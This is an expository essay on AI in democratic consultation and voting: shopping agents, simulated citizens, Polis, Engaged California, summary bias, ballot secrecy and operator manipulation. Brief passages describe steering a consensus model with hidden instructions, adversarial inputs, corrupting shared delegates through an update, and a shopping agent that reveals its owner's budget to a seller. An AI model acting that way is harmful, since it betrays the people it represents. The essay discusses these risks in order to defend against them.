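Human shoppers also favour products at the top of the page, and this experiment had no human comparison group. Rothschild argues that researchers too often compare agents with an ideal chooser instead of the person who would otherwise do the shopping. The newest models in the experiment almost always followed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand, and telling them to prioritise price reduced the "Overall Pick" label's effect on their choices. The models' biases probably matter most when the buyer has told them little.

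### When the seller knows what a buyer wants

Telling an agent more makes its choices better but can make them more expensive. Suppose Ana needs a desk for an awkward alcove. A standard desk sells for 150 euros and is worth 160 to her. A workshop can spend 180 to make one that fits, which would be worth 300 to her. If the workshop charges everyone 200, she gains 100. But if it learns that she works there ten hours a day and that nothing else fits, it can charge almost 290 before she would do better with the standard desk. The made-to-order desk creates 120 euros of value, but the workshop gets nearly all of it. If a second workshop could make the same desk, competition would push the price towards 180, and Ana would get most of the gain.

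Revealing information can still help a buyer when there is only one seller. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies buyers who can prove facts about themselves. In its first example, restated in euros, buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between €0 and €100, and the seller can make it at no cost. Without any disclosure, the seller charges €50 and half the buyers don't buy. If each buyer can only reveal everything or nothing, disclosure never helps, because anyone who reveals her exact value has to pay all of it, and the price for those who stay silent never drops below €50.

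Buyers can do better by proving only that their value lies in a certain range, such as 50 to 100 euros, 25 to 50, or 12.50 to 25. The seller's best price for each range is its lowest value, so everyone buys. Someone who values the product at 40 now gets it for 25, while someone who values it at 80 still pays 50. Buyers' average gain rises from 12.50 to 16.70 euros, and the seller's average revenue rises from 25 to 33.30. This works only if someone verifies buyers' claims, so that they can't falsely claim to be in a lower range. The seller and buyers would also have to settle on these ranges, because other outcomes are possible, including one in which all buyers reveal their exact values and the seller takes all the gains.

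When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help customers. Suppose two bakers are at opposite ends of a two-kilometre street, baking costs them nothing, and each kilometre of travel costs a customer 1 euro. If the bakers don't know where customers live, each charges 2 euros. A customer who lives halfway between them can prove her address to both, and competition for her business will drive their prices to zero. Her total cost, including travel, falls from 3 euros to 1. A customer who lives 200 metres from one baker should prove her address only to the other. The distant baker offers her bread for nothing, so the nearby one can charge only 1 euro, and her total cost falls from 2.20 to 1.20. Distance here can also represent differences in taste.

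These strategies require control over what each seller learns, which an AI agent may not give its owner. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for headphones from an AI seller. In some trials, the agent had no budget, only a description of the buyer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. The researchers had written six of these descriptions to suggest budgets between $50 and $500. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. Its estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the intended budget. When the agent instead had a secret dollar limit and no description, they rose by only 21 cents per dollar.

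Removing details about the buyer's job and lifestyle from the conversations hardly helped; the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The agent revealed the budget through how it shopped, for example by expressing concern about a $40 price difference. Because the profiles were invented, the experiment measures how well one model can recover the budget that a profile suggests. Real people with similar lives may be willing to pay very different amounts. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructing the agent to keep quiet can't solve the problem. They suggest sending requests through an intermediary that hides the buyer's identity, rotating between profiles, or pooling many buyers' requests, all of which would make the agent's choices less personal.

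## From a hundred participants to a whole population

A government can apply one law to a hundred million people almost as easily as to a hundred, so for governments the eighth premise is mostly about running the procedure, which means taking in what all those people want and passing it on to whoever decides. Most trials so far have been small. The abortion slate drew on 100 people, and the Habermas Machine worked with about five at a time. To scale up, researchers have proposed consulting simulated people, while public authorities have asked thousands of real people and used AI to process the answers.

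### Simulating a sample instead of everybody

A chatbot has no correct answer to look up when someone asks whether her country should have compulsory military service. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering such questions with simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE. The chatbot picks a relevant population, such as the people of the user's country, puts the question to simulations of individual members, and combines their answers into a reply. It also tells the user which population it simulated and how representative the reply is, and she may be able to choose a different population.

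Simulating every citizen for every question would be far too slow. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) simulate only a random sample of the population. For each question, a program that uses little compute predicts roughly what each simulation would answer and selects about ten to write replies.

The sample can be surprisingly small. For a population of *N*, a slate of *k* answers and a probability *δ* of failure, it needs

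*n* = ln(2*kN*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

people, where *ε* is how far a group may exceed its fair share of the population before the guarantee protects it. With ten answers, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.03, a city of 100,000 needs about 9,700 simulations and a world of eight billion needs about 16,000. (Kraiczy and colleagues quote roughly 9,000 for the world, which is the figure for *ε* = 0.04.) As in the sampling theorem of Fish and colleagues, the size of the population hardly matters. Precision is much more expensive, because halving *ε* quadruples the sample.

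To select the answers, the program gives each simulated person one token and requires *n/k* tokens for a place on the slate. Suppose three answers must represent six residents, so each place requires two tokens. Four residents would give the same answer, "keep the parking", and the other two would each say something different. The program looks for answers that a group with enough tokens would find close to their own, and gradually relaxes what counts as close. The four have enough tokens to fill two places straight away. The other two have one token each, so the third place goes to the answer that comes closest to suiting both. An ordinary clustering method might give each of the three opinions one place, although one is four times as common as either of the others.

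The guarantee resembles the one for slates of statements. Suppose there are ten answers, *ε* = 0.03, and 13% of the population would all like some answer to a certain degree. Then at least one of the ten must appeal to at least one of those people to nearly the same degree. A group of 23% can claim two answers, and so on, though as before, only one member of the group has to be satisfied.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how faithful the simulations are. The theory represents each person's view and each answer as a direction, and the person's rating of the answer is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match scores 1 and a right angle scores 0. Suppose everyone in a group is within 10 degrees of some answer. If each simulation is up to *α* degrees away from its person, and the program that predicts what the simulation would have written is off by up to *η* degrees,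 the guaranteed angle grows from 10 to 10 + 2*α* + 4*η*. With *α* = 10 and *η* = 5, it is 50 degrees, and the guaranteed rating falls from 0.98 to 0.64. This guarantee covers only the people in the sample. Extending it to everyone else also loosens it, and can turn 10 degrees into 40 even if the simulations are perfect.

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection step on two sets of simulations. The first imitated 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh, with about 1,000 extra questions that the researchers generated. The second imitated users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In both, the method satisfied the representation condition more often than ordinary clustering or random selection did, at every slate size from three to ten answers. It did worse as slates got longer, probably because longer slates have to represent smaller groups,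 which prediction errors affect more.

The researchers had no ratings from the real people, so they treated each simulation's answer as its person's actual opinion. The test therefore measures how well ten simulations represent a few hundred others. It doesn't measure how closely each simulation matches the person it is based on. Accurate simulations also take a long time to set up. Interviewing a sample of 16,000 people for two hours each would take 32,000 hours.

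One of their examples is the question of whether pension fund managers may consider ethics when they invest. About 80% of the simulated participants said yes. On a slate of four answers, a group needs 25% of participants to claim a place, so four answers in favor and none against could satisfy the condition. A user who read that slate to learn the arguments would miss the side held by one person in five.

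Simulated people can also debate each other before they answer, but a realistic debate is poor evidence that their answers represent the views of a real population. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared debates between AI agents with a real deliberative poll in Korea, in which citizens discussed a policy and recorded their views. It found that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions, and having agents change their minds because of what others said are separate properties, and a simulation can have one without the others.

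### Polis in Taiwan and Kentucky

Polis has collected opinions from large groups since before language models could read them. Participants vote on one another's short comments, and Polis groups people by their votes alone, according to *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), so two people who vote alike are placed in the same group even if they write in different languages.

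Polis's best-known use was in Taiwan's consultation on how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes Polis as one of several tools in that process, so its effect on the rules is hard to isolate. The largest conversation in the study belonged to Aufstehen, a German political movement, and had 33,547 participants. Mass participation was therefore possible without AI that could write, though somebody still had to read the comments.

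In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County added a language model to do that reading. The county expects to grow a lot by 2050, and local leaders asked residents what they wanted it to become. People wrote short ideas on a website and voted on each other's. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported at the launch that Polis would collect the answers and that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, would use AI to make sense of them. Over 33 days, 7,890 residents gave 1,034,868 responses, or about 131 each, according to the results site, *We Asked. You answered*.

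The AI's topic summaries were only an intermediate step, because a county plan has fixed chapters on subjects such as housing and transport. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how local planners combined the votes with ideas from the project's "pillar groups" of community leaders, sorted everything under the plan's chapters, and calculated a "Consensus Index" that measures how evenly support is spread. Suppose residents fall into two equal clusters. An idea with 70% support in both is a consensus, while one with 95% in one and 45% in the other is polarising, although both ideas average 70%. A committee that included members of several pillar groups then gave feedback on the analysis.

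Some results could have surprised officials. Residents disliked the idea of promoting Bowling Green as an "AI capital" and opposed more billboards along the motorway. Other results, such as support for better-paid jobs, were easy to guess.

The planners also made choices that no resident voted on. They paid special attention to ideas that came up both in the public vote and among the leaders, which disadvantages ideas that only residents raised. They describe some unpopular proposals as "gimmicky" or "ideologically charged", though the people who proposed them would probably describe them differently. The analysis is meant to inform the committee that will set the goals of the county's 2027 plan, so by April 2026 it had shaped the committee's agenda, but the committee had not yet chosen the goals.

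The project also inspired a national one. Napolitan News' *What Forbes is saying about Napolitan Institute's project with Google* reports that the pollster Scott Rasmussen visited Bowling Green and then worked with Jigsaw to look for ideals that Americans share. According to Ground News' *AI polling*, more than 2,400 people from all 435 congressional districts answered online prompts about freedom and equality. AI condensed their answers into 27 statements, most of which had the agreement of over 80% of participants.

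Five or six people per district are far too few to represent any one district, though all the participants together may represent the country. The high agreement may also be partly due to broad wording, since supporters and opponents of affirmative action can both endorse a line from Martin Luther King about how people should be judged. The result was a declaration for the country's 250th birthday, and no public body had to act on it.

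### Engaged California

California has a permanent programme, Engaged California, which has used AI in three consultations since 2025. The first was about recovery from the Los Angeles fires. It received 2,500 comments over six months, according to the California Governor's Office (2026), and led to 19 recommendations.

The second has the most useful public record, because the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes what went wrong. In August 2025, the state emailed its workforce of about 247,000 to ask how government could become more efficient. Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees (0.6%) took part, leaving 2,477 comments.

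The office planned to find the most popular solutions by having a language model extract the problems and solutions from each comment, then counting how often each one came up. This failed because the comments were long and full of context, and few of the extracted solutions matched one another. The office gave up on ranking and sorted the comments by subject instead.

Researchers first read a random sample of comments and drew up categories, which became 10 themes and 65 subthemes. The AI then labelled the remaining comments. Most got four subthemes or fewer, but when the AI couldn't interpret a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65. Such a comment would turn up in every search and add one to every count. Staff compared the AI's labels with the researchers', looked for themes that came up suspiciously often, rewrote the AI's instructions, and labelled the remaining hard cases themselves.

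The published result is a collection of comments that readers can browse by theme. It preserves much of the detail, but readers must do the aggregation that the office had hoped to automate. The office reports that the ideas are influencing several state programmes, and the Governor's Office adds that some are already in practice, but neither statement links a specific comment to a change.

The third consultation, on AI and work, was the first that all Californians could join. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). People described how AI was affecting their jobs and what they wanted government to do about it. They could also volunteer for live discussions later in the summer, according to California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald said these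 discussions would be among "a random and representative set of people". If the organisers chose only from volunteers, even a random choice would miss everyone who never signed up. Staff had a dashboard that showed which regions and industries they were hearing too little from. Government Technology reports that the raw data is open to independent analysts.

More than 2,700 people took part, or about one Californian in 14,000. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The recommendations will "help guide policy decisions", alongside laws such as SB 53, which the governor signed before the consultation began.

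### What disappears in the summary

In all of these projects, people could say much more than a ballot allows, and someone then summarised what they said. Organisers have to do this because no official can read a million responses. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes summarising central to its case for larger deliberations. A model can replace the teams that would otherwise read and sort the comments, so each extra participant adds little to the cost. But if the decision-maker sees only the summary, the bottleneck Schneier and Collins complained about has only moved from the ballot to the summary.

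Suppose 1,000 people comment on a new bus route. Most write about fares and frequency, 29 say that wheelchair users can't use the stops, and one points out that the bus won't fit under a railway bridge. A one-page summary with ten points will probably cover fares and frequency in detail. If each point represents 100 comments, the summary could leave out wheelchair access and still be proportional, because 29 comments are too few to justify a point. It could also leave out the bridge, which only one person mentioned, although that comment matters most to whether the route can run.

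A rule about fair shares can't protect that comment, because its value doesn't depend on how many people agree. Someone has to search separately for facts that would change the decision. Random sampling can miss such facts before anyone writes a summary. If one person in 10,000 knows about the bridge, a random sample of 9,000 people has a 41% chance of including no one who does.

Researchers have started to measure what summaries leave out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset that 7,500 people helped to create. The researchers had several language models summarise different numbers of opinions. They then trained a small model to judge as people would, so that they could evaluate at scale how representative, informative and neutral the summaries were. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. This means a summary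 can omit a view held by 3% of people, even though a ballot would have counted it.

A comment's chances of being reflected in a summary also depend on things unrelated to its content. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes how language models tend to neglect the middle of a long text and may be less faithful to languages with less training data. In a consultation, this could put someone at a disadvantage because of when she submitted her comment or because she wrote it in Hmong. One remedy the paper investigates is summarising in stages, so that the model works with shorter texts. As an easy check, organisers could shuffle the comments, run the summary several times and see which points appear in only some of the results.

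### Letting people check the summary

Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in consultation, proposes five standards for this kind of listening in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy). A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and let readers trace each claim to the comments behind it. The people it represents should be able to contest it, and it should be clearly connected to a decision. Noveck argues that AI has made listening so cheap that governments' main problem is now knowing how to do it well.

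Traceability usually means links from the summary to the comments. A reader who follows these links can catch an invented claim, because the comments won't support it, but can't find a comment that the model ignored, because nothing links to it. To catch omissions, organisers need links from each comment to the sentence that reflects it, and a list of the comments that no sentence reflects. Someone could search that list for the railway bridge. California's labelled collection comes fairly close, because every comment stays visible next to its labels.

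Participants need more than access to the data to contest a summary. An employee who finds her comment about unsafe equipment filed under "training" needs someone to report it to and a deadline for the reply. Few owners corrected their AI delegates on Habermolt, which suggests that few people will check a summary for errors unprompted. Organisers could instead send the draft to a random selection of participants, invite extra people whose votes put them far from the main clusters, and ask them all whether it includes their point.

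*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes a stricter limit on AI in systems that choose which arguments each citizen sees. A language model may help someone put her argument into words, because she can read the result and object before anyone else sees it. But fixed, public rules should decide who sees which argument, so that any citizen can redo the calculation and check why she saw what she did. These rules reduce completeness very little, by the paper's own measure. The approach would be harder to apply to a summary, since no simple rule can turn 2,000 comments into a page, but public rules could at least decide which comments to quote in full.

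### Turnout, satisfaction and influence

Reports on public consultations tend to open with the number of participants, which is a poor guide to how well they represent the population. If 30% of a town wants a bypass, and those residents are three times as likely as the others to take part, they will make up 56% of participants, whether 800 people join or 80,000. A random sample of 500 would usually come within about four percentage points of the true 30%. Counting responses instead of people makes a project look even better. Bowling Green's million responses came from fewer than 8,000 people.

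Large numbers of participants are still useful for finding ideas and objections, because only one person has to know about the bridge. A consultation can therefore produce good suggestions even if it is a poor estimate of how many people support them. The California office was wise to stop ranking solutions for this reason too, since a self-selected 0.6% of the workforce could not have shown what the other 99.4% wanted.

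Participants' satisfaction with a process can differ from what the process achieves. Someone may enjoy a friendly, well-run discussion that changes nothing, or hate a chaotic meeting that gets her street a crossing. Organisers who survey only the people who stayed to the end will miss those who left in frustration. Approval of the final text, such as the 80% agreement in the national project, measures how much people like the wording, but it is weak evidence of how they were treated during the process.

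Influence on the decision is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing what the authority would have done anyway. Californians asked for AI companies to be held accountable, and their governor was already signing laws on AI companies. Their support may have encouraged him to go further, or his office may have welcomed a report that agreed with him. Officials could make this easier to judge by publishing their plans before a consultation and explaining afterwards what they changed and why. (Whether they should be obliged to follow the result is a separate question.)

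A California bill, AB 2103, would require some of this. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the Office of Data and Innovation would have to report who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended, and what had become of the previous year's recommendations. Bowling Green residents will have a simpler test when their town's plan is finished, because they can check whether it protects farmland and provides for sidewalks, as they asked, and whether it calls the town an AI capital.

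## Ballot secrecy, control of the system and legitimacy

The ninth premise is that the people affected, including those who lose, can accept the result. An ordinary election gives a loser fairly plain reasons to accept it. Nobody could see how she voted, so nobody could punish or pay her for it, and her party's observers watched the count and could request a recount. Richer procedures put both ballot secrecy and this scrutiny of the count at risk.

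### When a ballot identifies the voter

If 4,000 people in a town tick A, a paper with a tick beside A could belong to any of them. But if voters rank ten candidates, there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, far more than the town has voters. A vote buyer can therefore tell a voter to put A first and arrange the other nine in an order nobody would naturally choose. If that order turns up in the count, the buyer knows that the voter did as agreed. The other nine candidates have 362,880 possible orders, so the buyer can give a different one to everybody he bribes.

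*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) says this trick is called the "Italian attack" because it was once common in Sicily. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains that Australia is especially exposed because voters there rank many candidates and a buyer can see completed ballots by volunteering as an observer. Observers make a count trustworthy, but they could also recognise a marked ballot.

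The defence depends on the voting rule. Under the Borda count, officials can separate the points for each candidate and shuffle them before anyone looks. Instant runoff requires each ranking to stay whole, because a voter's next choice counts only after her earlier choices are eliminated. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) proposes revealing only a random sample of ballots, so that a voter who disobeyed can claim that hers was not revealed. If officials revealed a tenth of the ballots, an obedient voter's ballot would have a one in ten chance of appearing. A buyer could still offer to pay if the ballot he wanted appeared, but he would have to offer ten times as much to give the voter the same average reward.

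Ordinary voting isn't perfectly secret either. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) points out that postal ballots and smartphones already let people prove how they voted. In a survey for *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), 26% of participants reported an instance of coercion or vote buying, most commonly by family members. The designers of *vVote* (2014), an electronic system, chose not to defend against Italian attacks because the existing paper ballots already allowed them.

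### Profiles that outlast the vote

Free text can identify its writer even if she has made no deal with a vote buyer. If a resident writes that she is a night nurse with twins and needs the last bus to the hospital, her colleagues will know who she is. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system in which an AI interviews people about their lives and other participants can explore the results. Everyone appears under a pseudonym, but clicking on a profile plays clips of the person's real voice beside a short life story. Participants had agreed to this, and some said the voices made the others seem real, but an employer or a former husband might also recognise a voice.

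A stored preference record is more sensitive than an old ballot paper, because whoever obtains it can predict the person's votes on future questions and, if they can also edit it, change those votes. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes a "simulation attack", in which a coercer gets hold of a voter's credentials and votes in her place. In an ordinary election he would have to do this every time, but if Ana has a delegate that votes continually, a controlling partner might need her phone for only ten minutes.

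Encryption solves part of the problem. Some electronic voting schemes can add up encrypted votes and prove the total is correct without opening anyone's ballot. This works for numbers, but a model that drafts a common statement has to read people's words, or something derived from them. If the model runs on Ana's own phone, her interview can stay there and only her votes need to leave. This protects her from the operator and from a break-in at its servers, but not from someone who makes her unlock the phone. A ranking of fifty statements could also identify her once it leaves the phone.

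A council could avoid much of this by using detailed input only to draft the options, then holding a short secret ballot on them. Even if someone dictated what Ana told the interviewer, he couldn't check her final vote. But the ballot would again leave out how strongly people feel.

### Where an operator can change the result

Whoever runs the system could bias it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys how this could happen in AI systems that take their ethics from society as a whole. It groups the opportunities for manipulation by whose values count, how the system measures them and how it combines them. A public consultation has the same opportunities for manipulation, and a language model adds two more.

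| What the operator controls | Counterpart in elections | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Electoral roll, voter identification rules | Exclusions, if the operator publishes the reasons |
| The questions | Wording of a referendum | A printed form easily, private interviews only from transcripts |
| The model | No close one; perhaps a helper who fills in other people's ballots | Its behaviour on test cases, if the version stays the same |
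| The summary | An official's report on a consultation | Claims against the comments; omissions with more difficulty |
| The aggregation rule | Electoral law, district boundaries | The whole count, if the rule is a formula and the votes survive |

Only the aggregation rule allows a recount in the usual sense. Two rival parties who apply the Schulze method to the same saved rankings must get the same result. Lazar and Manuali object that when a model writes a consensus statement, a rerun with different random settings would probably produce a different one. An operator could publish the model and fix the settings so that others could reproduce the text. But people also want to know whether the model gave one person's comment as much weight as another's, and reproducing the text would not show that.

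Auditors can test this to some extent. They could rewrite Ana's comment in Ben's style without changing its meaning, run the system many times with each version, and check whether the output includes her point equally often. The choice of model matters because simulations can be less accurate for some groups than others. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations of individuals tend to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If delegates have the same weakness, they will represent those people best.

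A recount can't catch an operator who picks the rule after seeing the preferences, because it would use the same rule and confirm the result. Baum warns that designers can choose a defensible method for an indefensible reason. In the example of the 23 voters, A, B or C won depending on which of three rules was used. An operator who already had those rankings could try all three rules and announce the one that gave the result he wanted. Announcing the rule before collecting preferences prevents this in a single consultation. It helps less with delegates, because the operator may have their owners' records before a question comes up. A separate body would have to set the rule and keep it in place for years at a time.

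Outsiders can interfere too. Baum lists hacking, inputs designed to fool a model, and deceiving or pressuring the people who build it. He also considers AI systems that have votes of their own. Someone could copy these systems until they outnumbered everybody else, or corrupt them all at once. Delegates that share a model could also be corrupted all at once, even if each belongs to a real person. Suppose 100,000 delegates favour A by 51,000 to 49,000. If a software update makes one in fifty of A's delegates switch, B wins by 50,020 to 49,980, and few owners would notice a change in their own delegate.

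### The dispute over legitimacy

Lazar and Manuali would object even if the operator were honest and the delegates accurate, because they think some of democracy's value doesn't depend on accurate results. Voting affirms that citizens are equals, it gives them control over those who govern, and taking part is one of the things that make a life go well. Someone who sends a delegate gets no practice at being a citizen, even if the delegate votes well.

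This objection is strong when a delegate replaces a vote that Ana would have cast herself. It is weaker for the dozens of decisions she would otherwise have missed. But if the delegate is convenient, she may gradually let it cast the votes she would have cast herself, too.

Lazar and Manuali also argue that people who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the outcome, because they can understand the process and see that they lost. If an opaque model declares the consensus, they can't inspect how it reached that result or rule out that somebody steered it with hidden instructions. Supporters of AI delegates can partly answer this objection by counting the delegates' votes by ordinary majority. The count is then as clear as any other, and each voter can judge whether her own delegate represents her. But she also has to believe that the model the delegates share didn't slant everybody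 else's.

They also think that open political debate already produces enough proposals, and that compromises fail because interests conflict. If so, AI that composes new options will help less in a real dispute than it did in experiments where participants had little to lose. They offer no direct evidence for this, and it probably varies by issue. A national abortion debate has had decades to produce options, while a town may never have considered closing its centre to cars only at weekends.

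Supporters reply that AI delegates should be compared with political representation as it is. A voter influences most laws only through a politician she may not have chosen, who knows little about her and hears more from people with money and time. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent voters badly, and say that delegates that followed their owners more faithfully would be worth testing. Ana could also dismiss her delegate any day, but she has to wait years to vote a politician out.

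*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* stresses that this control separates the proposal from an AI politician. AI politicians have done badly with voters. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support in successive elections and received only 516 votes in 2022.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, take a position between the two camps. They welcome AI summaries as "compasses" that help a public understand itself, and accept that a vote is an imperfect picture of what people want too. They then ask why a government shouldn't replace voting with the more sensitive instrument, and give three reasons against it:

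- Consent has to be informed. Everyone can see that each vote counts once, but nobody can see how a model weighs a paragraph.
- Citizens need someone to hold responsible, and a model can produce a plausible justification for anything without being answerable for it.
- If people believe that the system is wiser than they are, nobody will feel qualified to resist it.

A council could deal with the second problem by taking responsibility for whatever it adopts, but then the council makes the decision and the AI only advises. The third problem is the hardest to fix with better technology, because people will defer more to the systems as they improve.

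Revel and Pénigaud also compare AI tools with citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group meets for weeks or months to make recommendations. One advantage of assemblies is that members become a group that stands behind its proposals. But only about 8% to 13% of the people invited agree to serve, and the sponsors set the question. Whoever chooses an AI tool's model and writes its instructions is also a gatekeeper, and a less visible one than an assembly's sponsor, so Revel and Pénigaud are too generous when they suggest that open-ended AI tools have no such gatekeepers.

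### Cheap initiatives

A transparent vote can also go wrong. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) writes about citizen initiatives, which let people force a public vote by collecting enough signatures. He thinks these work as safety valves when parties ignore a grievance. Until now, activists needed years to draft a law and collect signatures. AI makes both easy, along with tailoring messages to each voter, so Altman expects initiatives to become more frequent.

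In Altman's fictional example, set in 2029, secretive backers use AI to draft a measure for mass deportations, gather signatures in days and fill online forums with invented mothers and retired soldiers. It passes with 58% of the vote. Ballots are secret and the count is honest, but voters have been arguing with people who don't exist. Altman calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and prefers "Augmented Deliberation", in which AI helps people discuss a measure before they vote on it. To achieve this, he proposes watermarks on AI-made content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms.

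The scenario is hypothetical, and Altman doesn't estimate how likely it is. Its mechanism is still plausible, because collecting signatures used to take enough work to filter out causes with few committed supporters. The scenario also weakens the case for letting delegates vote on many more questions, since every extra vote needs public attention that AI can't supply.

### What people say they would accept

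The 2026 experiment by Fulay and colleagues directly tested how people respond to losing a vote. In it, 181 Americans voted on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Whatever they chose, the system told them that the decision had gone the other way. Some had first given the AI a 45-minute interview, and some could explore other people's profiles and voices before they saw the decision.

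Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the profiles raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this estimate is less certain, and views on the policies hardly changed. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but it also reduced the profiles' effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took losing harder. If so, inviting people to say more may make it more difficult for them to accept defeat.

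The experiment also shows how easily an operator can win trust for a process that doesn't deserve it. To make the outcomes believable, the researchers selected the profiles so that average support matched the result they had already fixed. A few participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recordings among the profiles reassured them. The researchers had good scientific reasons for the deception, but a dishonest government could use the same display.

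*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a survey of 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Half read that a citizens' council would propose the sites, and half that an AI would, using data that included local acceptance. In both versions, a public authority had to approve the sites. Respondents thought the council gave citizens slightly more say, but their ratings of how fair the process was and how good the results would be did not detectably differ. The survey took place in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The two versions also differ in how citizens take part, so the small gap in perceived say may have little to do with AI.

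Other Germans were less favourable towards AI when they considered joining a discussion themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 people descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and randomly attributed each to AI or to human moderators. When humans did the tasks, 47.4% were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did. Average willingness was 0.30 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% with humans to 47.5% with AI. Of those who had refused an AI version at least once, 45% mentioned distrust or fear.

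Nobody in that study used an AI moderator, and people who do use one tend to be more positive. Tessler and colleagues report that most participants in the Habermas Machine trials felt they had influenced the result, and they almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. The two findings can both be true because experiments pay people to turn up, whereas people put off by AI would skip a real consultation and never find out whether they liked it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that attitudes to AI predicted who would be put off, so those who did take part would be unusually comfortable with the technology.

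Support also depends on what people compare AI with. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Respondents strongly preferred AI that helps them understand issues and choose for themselves. That fits the DeepMind experiment, in which participants were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves than when a delegate spoke for them.

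### Advising, setting the agenda and deciding

An AI system that only advises needs the lightest safeguards. If it summarises residents' views on the town centre for a council, the councillors still decide and residents can still vote them out. Participants need a summary they can trace and correct, an account of what the council did with it, and information about who will keep their words and for how long. If the council adopts every recommendation for years without checking the summaries against what residents said, the system is in effect making the decisions. Residents could detect this by counting how often the council departs from the advice.

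When AI drafts the options for a vote, people make the final choice, but they can't choose an option the system left out. The existing arrangement should therefore always be on the ballot, and the operator should publish its instructions to the model along with the drafts it rejected. Residents also need a way to add their own options. Altman's worry applies here, so the organisers should check that signatures supporting these options come from real people and leave enough time for debate before the vote.

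Binding uses, in which delegates' votes become law, require much stronger safeguards. Each verified person should have one delegate, the rule should be public long before the vote, and rival parties should be able to recount the saved votes. A voter should be able to see how her delegate intends to vote and overrule it. If she could also cancel its vote by casting her own in a polling booth, someone who controlled her phone would not control her vote. Courts would need a public body they could hold responsible, and losers would need a chance to reopen the question later. The last step should remain an ordinary vote on the finished text, because if a model wrote the law and nobody voted on it, there would be no votes to recount.
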